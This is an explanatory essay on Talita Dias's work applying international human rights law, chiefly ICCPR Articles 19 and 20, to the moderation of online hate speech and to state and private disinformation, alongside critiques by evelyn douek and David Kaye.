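# Talita Dias on human rights law, online speech and AI-driven disinformation

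## The treaty rules Dias starts from and what they ask of states and platforms

Talita Dias is an international lawyer who studies how existing international law applies to new technologies such as social media and AI. Much of her work concerns harmful speech online, including hate speech, war propaganda and disinformation (information that the speaker knows to be false). She starts from the view that human rights law already gives governments and platforms a baseline for dealing with such speech. She draws that baseline mainly from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 treaty that binds the states that have joined it. Dias concedes that the international rules on online hate speech are general and patchy, and she works mostly on making them specific enough to use.

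She qualified as a lawyer in Brazil and earned a master's degree and a doctorate in law at Oxford, according to Sessionize's *Talita Dias* page for conference organisers. She stayed there as a research fellow at Jesus College and at the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict. While at Oxford, she co-founded the Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace, which tries to clarify how far international law covers information technology. She then led research on cyber operations, online platforms and AI at Chatham House, the London policy institute. According to Just Security's *Talita Dias* page, she next became International Policy and Government Lead at Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, media organisations and civil-society groups. Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page still listed her in that post in May 2026.

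Dias's writing on hate speech begins in July 2021 with a two-part post on abuse in football, written with Sahil Thapa for the international law blog *EJIL: Talk!*. She explained her position most fully a year later in *Tackling online hate speech through content moderation* (Dias 2022), a working paper written as a chapter for a book on online hate in conflict-prone countries. She also co-authored the Oxford Statements, which set out the Oxford Process's views on international law in cyberspace.

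### Articles 2, 19 and 20

The ICCPR had 173 parties when Dias wrote, and she relies on three of its articles. Article 2 obliges each party to respect the treaty's rights, to secure them for people within its territory and jurisdiction, and to provide a remedy when someone violates them. Article 19 protects the freedom to hold opinions and to express them. Its third paragraph lets states limit expression, but only to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.

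Article 19 permits states to limit some speech, while Article 20 requires them to prohibit propaganda for war, along with any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Dias uses this difference to divide hateful speech into three classes: speech that states must ban, speech they may limit, and speech they must leave alone.

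Neither article mentions the internet, but the UN Human Rights Council declared in 2016 that people have the same rights online as offline. Barata (2025), in *Legal Approaches to Hate Speech Within the Internet Ecosystem*, treats this principle as basic to the whole system. A bigger difficulty is that the treaty defines almost none of its key words. It uses "hatred", "hostility" and "incitement" without defining them, and it never uses the term "hate speech".

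Lawyers apply a four-part test to limits under Article 19(3): legality, a legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality. Suppose riots have broken out between religious communities in a city. The government wants platforms to hide, for one week and in that city only, posts that compare one community to vermin but do not urge anyone to act.

The first requirement is legality, which means that a public law must describe the posts, the measure and the circumstances in words an ordinary user can follow. A minister's phone call to the platform fails this test, however good the cause. Second, the government needs a legitimate aim. Preventing more riots counts as protecting public order, and keeping the community safe counts as protecting the rights of others, but sparing the government embarrassment is not a legitimate aim. Third, the restriction must be necessary, so the government may not have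 the posts hidden if a milder measure, such as a warning label, would calm things down equally well. The last requirement, proportionality, involves weighing the protection gained against the speech lost. Hiding the posts for one week in one rioting city may be proportionate, but a permanent national ban on the same posts in peaceful times probably would not be.

Dias treats the last two steps as parts of a single necessity test, but the result is the same. In a similar example, she says that temporarily removing vague expressions of hatred may be justified during an armed conflict, even when they fall short of incitement, whereas a label may be enough in a more resilient society.

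### What states owe, at home and abroad

In Dias's account, Article 2 gives states two kinds of duty. They must respect rights, which means their own agents must not violate them. An official breaches this duty by inciting violence against a minority or by ordering a platform to delete lawful criticism. States must also protect rights by taking steps to prevent, stop and redress violations by companies, individual users and other states.

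The duty to protect is one of due diligence, so the state must make reasonable efforts but need not succeed. A government breaches the treaty if it had reasonable precautions available and took none, but not merely because a violent post stays online and someone gets hurt. Dias applies the duty to speakers as well as to the targets of hate speech, so a state must also make reasonable efforts to protect users from having harmless posts wrongly deleted by platforms.

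A platform's users may live far from its headquarters, so it matters whether these duties extend abroad. Dias follows the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the ICCPR, in tying jurisdiction to control. A state has jurisdiction abroad if it effectively controls the person whose rights are at stake, or if it controls a company whose activity foreseeably causes a violation. The broadest version covers control over the enjoyment of the right itself, which a state can exercise remotely through communications technology. On this view, a state that is home to a social media company, or that controls a server where the posts are stored, can owe duties to users on another continent.

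This part of her account is less secure. The Committee's interpretations carry weight but do not bind states, and the United States, home to most of the largest platforms, has long rejected this one. It reads Article 2 as covering only people who are both inside a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Dias partly avoids this problem by arguing that Article 19 and the incitement rule in Article 20 also reflect customary international law. Customary law binds every state, including those that have not ratified the treaty, and in her view it has no such territorial limit. But her argument depends on states agreeing on the rules, and whether they agree on Article 20 is open to doubt.

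### What companies should do

Companies have no direct obligations under the ICCPR, but they have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted in 2011. The principles are non-binding. Under them, companies are expected to avoid harming people's rights and to put right the harm they cause. Dias describes this as a social responsibility that companies take on voluntarily.

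She nevertheless wants companies to follow the same substantive standards as states, mostly for practical reasons. She writes that her three classes and the measures that go with them should guide social media platforms, search engines and private messaging services. Definitions of hate speech differ between national laws and between platforms, and a company that faces several of them at once tends to delete too much. A shared legal vocabulary would ease the pressure to do so.

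Dias names three situations in which the treaty can also help a platform against a government. In the first, state actors spread the hate speech themselves, as she says happened in Myanmar, Brazil and the United States. In the second, a government silences critics or minorities on the pretext of fighting hate speech, and she gives Turkey, Israel and Russia as examples. In the third, the state has too little law on hate speech, which leaves platforms and users unsure of the rules.

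The second is the most convincing, and even sceptics accept it. A company that refuses a censorship order has a stronger case if it can cite the government's own treaty obligations and not just its own rules. Facebook took this approach in Thailand in 2020, when the government ordered it to block a million-member group that criticised the king. Facebook said it would challenge the order on human rights grounds, but it blocked the group in the meantime.

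### Whether only law may limit speech

This advice to companies is hard to reconcile with a claim in the 2022 paper about speech that the treaty protects in principle but allows states to restrict. Dias writes that it is not enough for companies to regulate such speech through community standards, the rules that platforms publish for their users. She argues that limits in the public sphere "can only be made by law" and are a state prerogative. She applies this principle to dominant platforms such as Facebook, Twitter (now X) and YouTube because they have become part of the public sphere. She concludes that states must pass laws specifying which kinds of hate speech platforms may restrict, in what circumstances and how.

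Taken strictly, this would rule out voluntary moderation of such speech. In a country without a suitable statute, a dominant platform would have to leave up every racist insult short of incitement, because its own rules would give it no authority to act. That is hard to reconcile with the advice that companies should voluntarily adopt human rights standards. It also lacks a clear legal basis, because Article 19(3) addresses states, and a company cannot breach the legality condition of a treaty that does not bind it.

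A milder reading works better. The duty to protect covers speakers, and a state that lets a dominant platform delete protected speech on whatever terms it likes has arguably failed them. The state cannot excuse that failure by pointing to the company's rules. Community standards would then remain permissible, and the state would owe users the statute. Dias's phrase "not enough" fits this reading, but her words "only" and "prerogative" do not. She also describes legality as a safeguard against arbitrary limits by private entities, and the paper does not resolve the tension.

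Dias draws heavily on a 2019 study of online hate speech, *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, by David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression. She also cites his 2018 report on content moderation for the claim that community standards fall short. But that report's central recommendation was that companies should write human rights principles into their terms of service and hold those rules to the standards of legality, necessity and legitimacy that bind states. For Kaye, then, a company rule can serve much of the purpose of a law if it is precise and public, whereas Dias wants an actual law.

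Her version is risky because the governments that abuse hate speech laws would be among those writing them. Dias recognises this, and warns that broad definitions combined with heavy penalties for leaving content up can legitimise private censorship. Her remedy is to let courts make the final decision, which depends on the courts being independent.

### Can a treaty for states guide a company?

Kaye's proposal won wide support among academics and civil-society groups, but some who share its aims doubt how much it can achieve. Barrie Sander works through what it would require of platforms' rules, transparency and appeals systems, but cautions in *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms* against treating human rights as a panacea. The legal scholar evelyn douek (2021) offers a more sustained critique in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*.

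The critique is friendly. As douek sees it, human rights law offers platforms a common vocabulary, some legitimacy and a basis for resisting authoritarian governments, and no obviously better alternative exists. But douek questions whether consulting it would ever lead a platform's lawyer to adopt a policy that the company would not have adopted anyway. It adds little in easy cases such as incitement to genocide, which Facebook already knows is wrong. In hard cases, where platforms most need guidance, the law often allows several answers.

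douek takes an example from the legal scholar Brenda Dvoskin: filters that scan posts at upload. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that European law permits such filters in some cases and may even require them, but the American Convention on Human Rights forbids prior restraint of speech. When douek wrote, no decision under the ICCPR had settled the matter, so a platform that wanted to follow "human rights law" had to choose for itself.

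The Guiding Principles also fit the role of platforms poorly. They deal most naturally with matters such as supply chains and labour conditions, where a company should simply avoid doing harm. A platform has to weigh one user's speech against another's safety or equality, and the Principles give little guidance on how to do that. It must also do this billions of times, which makes the careful individual assessment that human rights lawyers favour largely impractical.

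Dias and douek also differ on how much states agree about Article 20. Several states have entered reservations to it, formal statements that limit what they accept in a treaty. Dias reads these narrowly, arguing that some states reserve the right not to pass further laws, but none has questioned that incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence is unlawful. But douek quotes a judge of the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, who concluded in a dissent that the reservations reveal "profound disagreement". Dias may well be right that states accept the principle, but Article 20 is a duty to legislate, and a state that declines to legislate has not agreed to the part that matters most for platforms.

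The most serious worry in douek's article is that companies embrace human rights language because it requires little of them. Twitter and Facebook made their early statements in 2018 and 2019, and Facebook adopted its first human rights policy in 2021. Later events give the worry some support. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's owner, loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. Three months later its Oversight Board criticised it for acting hastily and for publishing nothing about any prior human rights review. The EU's Digital Services Act, which was still a proposal when Dias wrote, now obliges the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, but this is a duty under EU law. As of 2026 the ICCPR still places no direct obligation on companies.

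Dias does not answer Douek by name, but her paper contains material for a reply. She offers more detailed criteria for judging necessity and proportionality, such as the speaker's influence and whether similar posts have led to violence before. She also adds one of her own, the vulnerability of the people targeted. These criteria narrow a platform's discretion but do not remove it.

Dias's better reply to douek is the awkward claim that legislatures have to define the restrictions and courts must be able to correct the results. A large part of douek's concern is that platforms are poorly placed to fill the gaps in vague standards, which let them present their own choices as legal conclusions. Under Dias's approach, platforms would no longer fill those gaps alone. But statutes would vary from country to country, so platforms would lose the single global rulebook that made human rights law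 attractive to them in the first place. In a state like Turkey or Russia, a platform could end up citing the ICCPR against a statute that Dias's approach had called for.

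## Three classes of online hate speech and how each should be moderated

The statutes Dias wants would have to specify how platforms should handle each kind of hateful post, so her 2022 working paper assigns particular measures to each of her three classes of hate speech. She uses the term broadly, for any expression of hatred towards people, or dehumanisation of them, based on a protected characteristic such as race, sex or religion.

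### Prohibited speech

This class comes from Article 20, whose ban on incitement mentions only national, racial and religious hatred. Dias extends the ban to other protected groups, following Kaye, who argued in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (2019) that it should cover every ground that human rights law now protects, including sex, disability, sexual orientation and migrant status. European law has not gone as far. Alkiviadou notes in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?* (2025) that the EU's 2008 Framework Decision on racism and xenophobia still omits sex, gender identity and sexual orientation.

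Dias relies on the Rabat Plan of Action for the threshold. Experts adopted the plan at a UN meeting in Morocco in October 2012, and it is the appendix to a 2013 report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), *Informe de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas*. The plan defines "hatred" and "hostility" as intense, irrational enmity towards a group. "Advocacy" requires an intention to promote that hatred publicly, and "incitement" means statements that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against the group's members.

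Dias takes two conditions from these definitions: the speaker must act intentionally, and the speech must create an imminent risk. A post can qualify even if nobody acts on it. The plan rules out negligence and recklessness, which protects people who merely pass material on.

Speech can be prohibited without being a crime. The plan proposes a six-part test for criminal cases: context, the speaker's standing, intent, content and form, reach, and the likelihood of harm. According to Faith4Rights' *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page guide to the plan, a statement must satisfy all six parts to count as an offence. Less serious incitement can lead to civil or administrative penalties instead.

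The clearest cases are direct calls to assault or kill members of a protected group, and Dias wants platforms to remove these as quickly as possible. A moderator or an automated system may stop the post first and examine it later, as long as a human reviews the decision and the author can contest it. The review matters because a user may be quoting the call in order to condemn it. She also wants states to make platforms keep a public database of examples of prohibited speech, with a short explanation of the harm each caused or could cause.

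In doubtful cases, Dias would have platforms "err on the side of freedom". If a platform cannot quickly tell whether a post is prohibited, it should leave the post up with a warning label or a lower ranking until someone has studied it properly. The label seems the better choice because users can see it and object, whereas they may never notice a lower ranking.

### Limited speech

Limited speech, which falls under Article 19(3), includes pejorative or discriminatory language that attacks people for who they are but does not incite anyone to act. Depending on the case, a label, reduced visibility or removal may pass the four-part test. Dias rules out automated removal for this class, even if temporary.

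She considers necessity and proportionality too broad to guide a moderator's daily decisions, so she adopts five more specific factors, citing work by Susan Benesch and the Dangerous Speech Project:

- context, including whether similar content has led to violence or discrimination before;
- the speaker's power or popularity;
- how easily the audience might be persuaded or moved to act;
- the degree of hatred, including how direct or specific the post is;
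- the means of dissemination, including amplification by algorithms and bots.

Dias adds the vulnerability of the people targeted, which she defines as the systemic or historical denial of their rights because of a protected characteristic. The more vulnerable they are, the more likely hate speech is to harm their mental wellbeing or make them censor themselves.

Her list overlaps with the Rabat test but leaves out intent, so a clumsy joke can score as badly as deliberate abuse. The omission makes some sense, since the Rabat test is used to decide whether someone has committed a crime, while her list is meant to help a moderator choose a measure. The list also leaves out the value of the speech itself, although she wrote a month later that political speech and statements in the public interest deserve heightened protection. Kaye would have companies use the Rabat factors, including intent,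 but apply them less strictly than a criminal court would.

### Free speech

Hateful speech must stay up if it falls below the Article 20 threshold and restricting it would fail the four-part test. In Dias's view, most of this speech attacks institutions such as a religion, a government or a state. Human rights law protects people, so an insult to a doctrine does not by itself violate anyone's rights. The Human Rights Committee considers blasphemy laws incompatible with the ICCPR except where the speech also amounts to incitement under Article 20, and the Rabat experts called for their repeal. Kaye points out that the European Court of Human Rights has been more lenient towards states that keep such laws.

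When a post stays up, Dias still recommends teaching people how social media algorithms work, encouraging replies that challenge hateful posts, and letting users opt out of platform-curated feeds.

### Applying the factors

Suppose a militia leader in a town where riots have begun tells followers to kill members of a minority. Fans send monkey emojis to a Black footballer who missed a penalty, and a blogger calls the national church a fraud. Dias uses all three kinds of speech as examples, and her factors distinguish them fairly well.

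| Factor | Call to kill | Monkey emojis | Attack on the church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Riots under way | Old racist trope in football | No recent violence against believers |
| Speaker | Leader with a following | Mostly ordinary fans | Blogger with few readers |
| Audience | Angry supporters | Other fans who may join in | General readers |
| Degree of hatred | Explicit call to kill | Dehumanising, no call to act | Aimed at an institution |
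| Dissemination | Post spreading quickly | Hundreds of public replies | Ordinary blog post |
| Vulnerability | High | High | Low |
| Result | Prohibited: remove promptly | Limited: hide, demote or remove | Free: leave up |

A call to kill is easy to classify during a riot, but harder if the same words come from a user with twelve followers in a peaceful country. Dias treats direct calls to kill as plainly prohibited, yet her threshold requires an imminent risk, which this post would hardly create. A platform would probably remove it anyway, and few people would object, but the removal would be based on the post's wording rather than its risk.

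The emoji's meaning depends much more on context. Oxford Internet Institute's *AI's coming home* warns that banning harmless uses of such emojis would raise free speech concerns. But abusers have turned to symbols as platforms have become better at detecting slurs and threats, according to Media Diversity Institute's *One Missed Penalty Away from Hate*. In 2026 Meta's Oversight Board reviewed several such cases, including a Brazilian Facebook post that combined a monkey clip with references to football clubs. Owono (2026), in *Meta Action on Emoji-Based Racism is Welcome as World Cup Begins*, welcomed Meta's response on behalf of players and other users who face such abuse.

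Dias's extra factor matters most in this case. Without it, the argument for removal would be fairly weak, because the fans have little influence and nobody is urging violence. Kaye reaches a similar result by arguing instead that states may limit speech that targets an identifiable victim, even if it incites nobody, to protect that person's rights. A warning label would do little for the footballer, who has already seen the emoji. Hiding such replies before the player reads them would help more.

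The attack on the church would be judged differently if it targeted a minority's mosque and were posted during the riots. Dias wants moderators to check whether a post that appears to attack an institution is really aimed at its members. If it is, the post may be limited or even prohibited.

### The narrower reading of August 2022

A month after the working paper, Dias set out a revised scheme in *Options for a Peace Settlement for Ukraine*, a post on the international law blog *Opinio Juris*. The scheme's top tier, international crimes, includes direct and public incitement to genocide, which prosecutors can prove without showing that anyone acted on it. It also includes hate speech that instigates or assists genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, but prosecutors must then prove both intent and a causal link to the crime. This tier mostly subdivides the prohibited class, since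 the paper already gave incitement to genocide as an example of prohibited speech.

Dias suggests a more important change to the tier below, which is to read Article 20(2) as covering only imminent incitement to violence or other serious harm. She hopes this could win over the United States, which still reserves the right not to legislate under the article. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court allowed governments to punish advocacy only if it is directed at inciting imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. Dias notes that the United States also drafted a similar rule against incitement to "lawless violence" in the American Convention on Human Rights.

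The paper and the post both require an imminent risk, but they differ on what must be at risk. Under the paper, a message urging landlords to turn away Roma families that week could be incitement to discrimination, which platforms should remove. Under the post, the message would be prohibited only if losing access to housing counts as "serious harm", which Dias does not define. Otherwise it would be limited speech, which a state may restrict but does not have to.

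The paper accepts that the convention against racial discrimination requires states to criminalise the spread of ideas of racial superiority, but in the post, Dias suggests limiting that duty to imminent incitement too.

The narrow reading fits the treaty's wording poorly because Article 20(2) lists discrimination and hostility alongside violence. It works better as a minimum that nearly every state could accept than as a full account of what the article means. Dias presents it as possible common ground and does not withdraw the wider reading.

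### Holocaust denial

In both texts, Dias treats Holocaust denial as limited speech. She argues that many societies may need to ban the denial of certain historical facts, such as the Holocaust in Europe, but that elsewhere the risk is too small to justify any restriction. She acknowledges that Kaye and ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, disagree.

In the post, she cites *Faurisson v. France* (1996), in which the Human Rights Committee upheld the conviction of a French academic who had denied that the Nazis used gas chambers to kill Jews. But in 2011 the Committee declared that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with Article 19. Kaye relies on that statement, but he leaves room for restricting Holocaust denial if authorities first assess each case against the Rabat factors.

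The disagreement is about whether a country's history can justify a general ban or the state must show a danger in each case. Kaye has the better argument under the ICCPR, because the Committee requires a state to identify the precise threat and does not defer to the state's knowledge of local conditions. The European Court of Human Rights gives states more room to criminalise genocide denial, but Dias bases her framework on the ICCPR.

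A narrower law would be easier to defend. The EU's Framework Decision requires states to punish genocide denial when it is likely to incite violence or hatred, and lets them limit the offence to those cases. Such a law would still cover the speech that worries Dias most, without punishing every false opinion about the past.

### Making platforms look for prohibited speech

Dias also wants states to ensure that platforms "proactively moderate prohibited content", if possible before recommendation systems make it go viral. She is concerned about speed, since removing a call to violence two days later may be too late.

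Kaye opposed such duties in paragraph 67 of his 2018 report on content moderation. He urged states not to require "proactive" monitoring or filtering, arguing that it conflicts with the right to privacy and is likely to amount to censorship before publication. Dias cites the report repeatedly but does not answer this objection. On prompt removal, she cites a 2018 European Commission recommendation that Kaye criticised in the same report for encouraging active monitoring and filtering.

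Her proposal is narrower than a general filter because it targets prohibited speech, but a platform must still scan every post to find that speech. This scanning intrudes on privacy, and the problem is worse for private messaging services, to which she also applies her framework.

EU law is consistent with Kaye's position on this point. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act forbids general obligations on platforms to monitor what users post or to look for illegal activity. Platforms may search voluntarily, but the Act relies mainly on notices, which platforms must handle without undue delay. Alkiviadou describes a code of conduct on hate speech, brought under the Act in January 2025, that commits its signatories to reviewing within 24 hours at least half of the notices they receive.

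Dias has some support elsewhere in Europe. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that states may make news portals liable for failing to remove clearly unlawful comments without delay, even if nobody has reported them. However, the Court did not require states to do so, and it distinguished news portals from social media. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 comes closer to what Dias wants, because it requires platforms to take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering certain kinds of illegal content.

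Such duties may lead platforms to remove too much. Alkiviadou cites a 2024 study from The Future of Free Speech, where she works. It found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of comments removed from Facebook and YouTube in France, Germany and Sweden were legal. Platforms also remove many lawful comments under their own rules, so the figures do not show how many removals were due to legal pressure.

States could avoid much of the problem by requiring platforms to catch only copies of known incitement. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach in 2019, when it held that a national court may order Facebook to remove posts identical or equivalent to one the national court has already found unlawful. A duty limited to copies would not catch the first post in a riot, though, where Dias's argument for speed is strongest.

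### Fragile settings

Dias warns young democracies and countries affected by conflict against copying Western laws on online speech, which have repeatedly been challenged on human rights grounds. She instead proposes minimum requirements. Laws must contain clear definitions, a post's author and its target must both be able to appeal, and people who report posts should normally stay anonymous. Platforms, public bodies and courts should disclose what they restrict and the legal basis for it, and courts must make the final decision.

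Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large platforms to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint. By 2020, Alkiviadou reports, more than twenty countries had adopted or proposed similar laws, including Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. This is dangerous because these governments could copy the deadlines and fines without having Germany's independent courts.

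Dias praised Germany for later adding an appeals system and arbitration to its NetzDG law. The Digital Services Act, which has since replaced most of NetzDG, requires platforms to explain removals. Most platforms must also handle complaints and engage with out-of-court dispute bodies, and users can still go to court.

However, court proceedings are slow. In one set of European cases cited by Alkiviadou, an average of 778 days passed between the alleged speech offence and the end of the first trial. Dias suggests special online courts that would receive evidence electronically and have their decisions carried out directly on the platform. Recognised outside moderators could settle many disputes before they reached a judge.

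That would make bringing a case cheaper and quicker, but the Rabat experts also found that victims of incitement often lack legal help or do not trust the courts. They described a widespread problem that a faster procedure would not fix: authorities fail to prosecute real incitement while using vague laws against minorities.

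## Disinformation and the difference between state and private speakers

Dias classifies hate speech by how dangerous it is, largely regardless of whether it is true. For disinformation, she first considers who is speaking. She argues that a state may not spread claims it should know to be false, whereas private people keep some protection even when they lie.

She develops this argument in three texts. The earliest is her August 2022 post on a peace settlement for Ukraine. In June 2023 she presented *Limits on Information Operations Under International Law* (Dias 2023) at a cyber conflict conference in Tallinn. *Study on International Norms for Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI)* (Dias 2023), written for a policy dialogue between the EU and Canada, followed five months later.

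### Information operations and FIMI

Dias defines an information operation as any use of digital resources to change or reinforce the attitudes or behaviour of an audience. The term covers hate speech, disinformation, misinformation, propaganda and malinformation. Misinformation, like disinformation, is false, but the person spreading it does not know that. Propaganda presents facts or opinions selectively to sway people, and may contain nothing untrue. Malinformation is accurate information released to cause harm, such as a private home address.

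The same forged letter can be disinformation when an intelligence agency posts it and misinformation when a retired teacher shares it. The definition is also broad enough to include advertising and public health campaigns, so a lawyer cannot tell from the label alone whether anyone has broken a rule.

The EU's diplomatic service uses the narrower concept of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), meaning intentional, coordinated and manipulative behaviour that threatens political processes or values and is mostly not illegal. Analysts look for patterns, such as hundreds of new accounts posting one link within minutes, much as security teams look for signs of malware. Dias finds this useful because officials can respond quickly, without first establishing whether a message is true or who sent it.

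Lawyers must ask who is behind a campaign, because international law binds mainly states, and what the campaign says, because its content affects whether a government may limit it. The concept of FIMI therefore postpones disputes over attribution and content until a government wants to take legal action. It also leaves out honest mistakes, isolated posts, harmful leaks of accurate information and purely domestic campaigns, all of which the law may cover.

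### The argument step by step

Dias holds that freedom of expression belongs to individuals and, under some treaties, to companies, but not to states, which are "abstract public entities". This alone does not forbid a state to lie, because lacking a right to do something is different from having a duty not to do it. A ban on state lies therefore needs a separate rule, and Dias offers a narrow one and a wide one.

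In the 2022 post, Dias says that states may not make or sponsor statements they should know to be false, "at the very least" when doing so amounts to a prohibited intervention in another state's affairs. In the Tallinn paper, Dias bases a wider rule on the public's right to receive information. Under that rule, a state may not mislead people at home or abroad, whether or not harm follows.

The narrow rule is much easier to defend. To support the wide one, Dias relies heavily on a non-binding 2017 joint declaration by free-expression monitors from the UN and three regional bodies. Article 19 protects the freedom to receive information, but it does not expressly guarantee that information from one's government will be accurate. Applying the rule to foreign audiences also requires the broad view of jurisdiction that the United States rejects.

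Unlike states, private speakers have the protection of Article 19, which covers information of all kinds, including false information. Any government restriction on a private falsehood must therefore pass the four-part test. Stopping a falsehood is not in itself a legitimate aim, so the government has to show what the claim threatens.

The speaker's knowledge affects which measures are proportionate. In the post, Dias accepts content moderation and civil liability for people who spread disinformation deliberately, but says the law should not sanction those who spread it unknowingly. She reserves criminal penalties for the gravest cases and gives defamation as an example. The example is odd because the Human Rights Committee has urged states to consider decriminalising defamation. By November 2023 Dias had a narrower view of criminal law's role, saying it is for speech such as incitement to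 violence, "not information manipulation".

### What states owe each other

The narrow rule depends on non-intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another in its internal or external affairs. The International Court of Justice gave the standard account in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American support for armed rebels. To break the rule against intervention, interference must be coercive and must concern a matter that the target state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy.

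Dias argues that deception, and not only threats or force, can coerce a state by making it do what it otherwise would not. On her reading, a coercive purpose, method or effect is enough, so a campaign can breach the rule against intervention even if it fails. She notes that the Court wrote of "methods of coercion" and did not mention results. She also cites a UN General Assembly declaration against hostile propaganda spread "for the purpose of" intervention. But the declaration dates from 1981, and most Western states voted against it.

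The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict's *The Oxford Statement on the Regulation of Information Operations and Activities* avoids this dispute. It calls on states to refrain from information operations that would violate sovereignty or non-intervention, but that clause does not specify which operations would. According to Dias, its signatories include 121 international lawyers.

Dias also relies on sovereignty, which a state can violate without coercion by interfering with another state's inherently governmental functions, such as elections, tax collection or defence. The UK denies that sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right, but Dias says most states that have taken a position treat it as one.

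A state can also be responsible for campaigns that other people run from its territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. On this principle, no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Dias would apply it to a government that knows a troll farm on its soil is disrupting a neighbour's election, which would have to make reasonable efforts to stop the operation.

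The no-harm principle goes further by requiring states to take appropriate measures against significant cross-border harm, even when the activity causing it is lawful. An early case concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States. Lawyers disagree about whether the principle covers non-physical harm. Dias thinks it does, partly because it originally covered damage to people's reputations. How much a state must do depends on its resources, and it is normally responsible only if the harm occurs.

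Extending the principle to non-physical harm is risky. An authoritarian government could demand that a neighbour silence exiled journalists by claiming that their reporting damages trust in its institutions. As a safeguard, Dias requires that measures against private speakers still pass the four-part test. She applies the same safeguard to a 1936 broadcasting convention, which still binds 29 states, including Russia, and requires them to stop false broadcasts likely to harm "good international understanding".

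### A false polling date

Suppose a country votes on Sunday, and on Friday a post falsely announces that voting in the capital has moved to Monday.

If a foreign intelligence agency wrote the post, it has no right to freedom of expression. The agency is interfering with an election, so on the majority view it violates sovereignty. On Dias's view, it also breaches the principle of non-intervention if it uses the lie to force a different electoral outcome, even if nobody misses the vote. The target state may demand an end to the operation and seek reparation. If necessary, it may take proportionate countermeasures, which for Dias can include disabling the computers involved after a formal complaint. It may not respond with unlawful information operations.

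Suppose a local party activist wrote the post, knowing the date was wrong. The activist has a right to speak, but the government can probably justify having the post removed if a clear election law covers false voting instructions. The aim is to protect other people's right to vote, and a warning label might not reach enough of them by Sunday. Civil liability could also be proportionate.

Imprisoning people for disinformation would be hard to reconcile with Dias's later position. American prosecutors took a harsher approach to Douglass Mackey, who had posted images in 2016 telling Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. A jury convicted Mackey in 2023, but an appeals court overturned the verdict two years later because prosecutors had not proved a conspiracy.

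A third user believes the post and copies it to help friends. Dias would not punish this user, but the copy misleads voters as much as the original. Her rule on innocent error does not clearly settle what should happen to the copy, but the sensible reading is that a platform may correct or remove it without penalising the account. She generally prefers labels and reduced visibility for lawful but harmful campaigns, although a wrong polling date two days before a vote seems to justify an exception.

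A single disinformation campaign may involve a state agency that plants a false claim, an activist who amplifies it, and thousands of others who share it in good faith. A moderator sees identical posts and has little evidence of what each user knew. Dias's distinction between lies and mistakes is therefore more useful to a court deciding on a penalty than to a platform deciding what to do with a post in the next hour.

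State-funded media are harder to classify as state or private speakers. The EU banned the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Pijpers (2025), in *Disinformation in cyberspace*, describes the protests that followed, especially from journalists. RT France was a French company funded by the Russian state. The EU's General Court upheld the ban, but only after examining it as a limit on the company's freedom of expression. Even when a broadcaster has no right to freedom of expression, its audience has a right to receive information.

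The distinction between state and private speakers is also unclear for politicians. Dias recommends heightened protection for information published by public officials, but the general law of state responsibility attributes officials' statements to the state when they act in an official capacity. That test is difficult to apply to posts on a president's personal account.

### Whether a lie must cause harm

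A false polling date reduces turnout only if someone believes it and stays at home. Opinio Juris' *Information Operations in International Humanitarian and Criminal Law* (2021) raises this difficulty for the law of armed conflict. Apart from mental harm, disinformation injures civilians only when somebody chooses to act on it, and the speaker usually does not control that person. Hollis (2018) drew a broader conclusion in *The Influence of War; The War for Influence*, doubting that international law could govern operations that work on people's minds, except in a few cases such as encouraging genocide.

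Dias accepts that the link between false information and harm is usually indirect, but replies that international law has no general test of causation, so the link required depends on the rule in question. She largely concedes that this is a problem for the ban on using force and the duty not to take life, because a speaker will rarely breach them except as an accomplice. Non-intervention is different because it covers support for other people's coercive acts and, on her reading, unsuccessful attempts. Due diligence depends on whether the state could have foreseen the harm. Under human rights law, a state can breach its duty to protect life even when nobody dies.

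This reply works well for specific lies, since anyone can foresee that a wrong polling date may keep people from voting or that a fake medical treatment may kill, but less well for gradual harms such as declining trust in institutions, which have many other causes. Dias cites growing research on the effects of information operations. But van Benthem, Dias and Hollis (2023), in *Information Operations under International Law*, judged that Russia's wartime campaigns had so far had limited success with Ukrainian and Western audiences. If governments could restrict speech whenever some loss of trust was foreseeable, they could restrict much ordinary political argument.

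### Whether a lie can coerce

Even if causation is not a problem, non-intervention requires coercion, and governments disagree about whether disinformation can be coercive. Benincasa (2023) compares their published positions in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Disinformation and International Law*. Poland and New Zealand accept that broad campaigns can be coercive if they affect a sovereign function. Germany looks at a campaign's scale and effects. The UK says that covert interference in elections may qualify in some cases, while the United States, Italy and the Netherlands take a middle position. According to Benincasa, Canada and Finland do not think disinformation can be coercive. Canada was therefore a sceptical audience for Dias's study. Benincasa adds that no state had responded to foreign disinformation by directly alleging a violation of international law, which leaves little state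 practice to support any of these positions.

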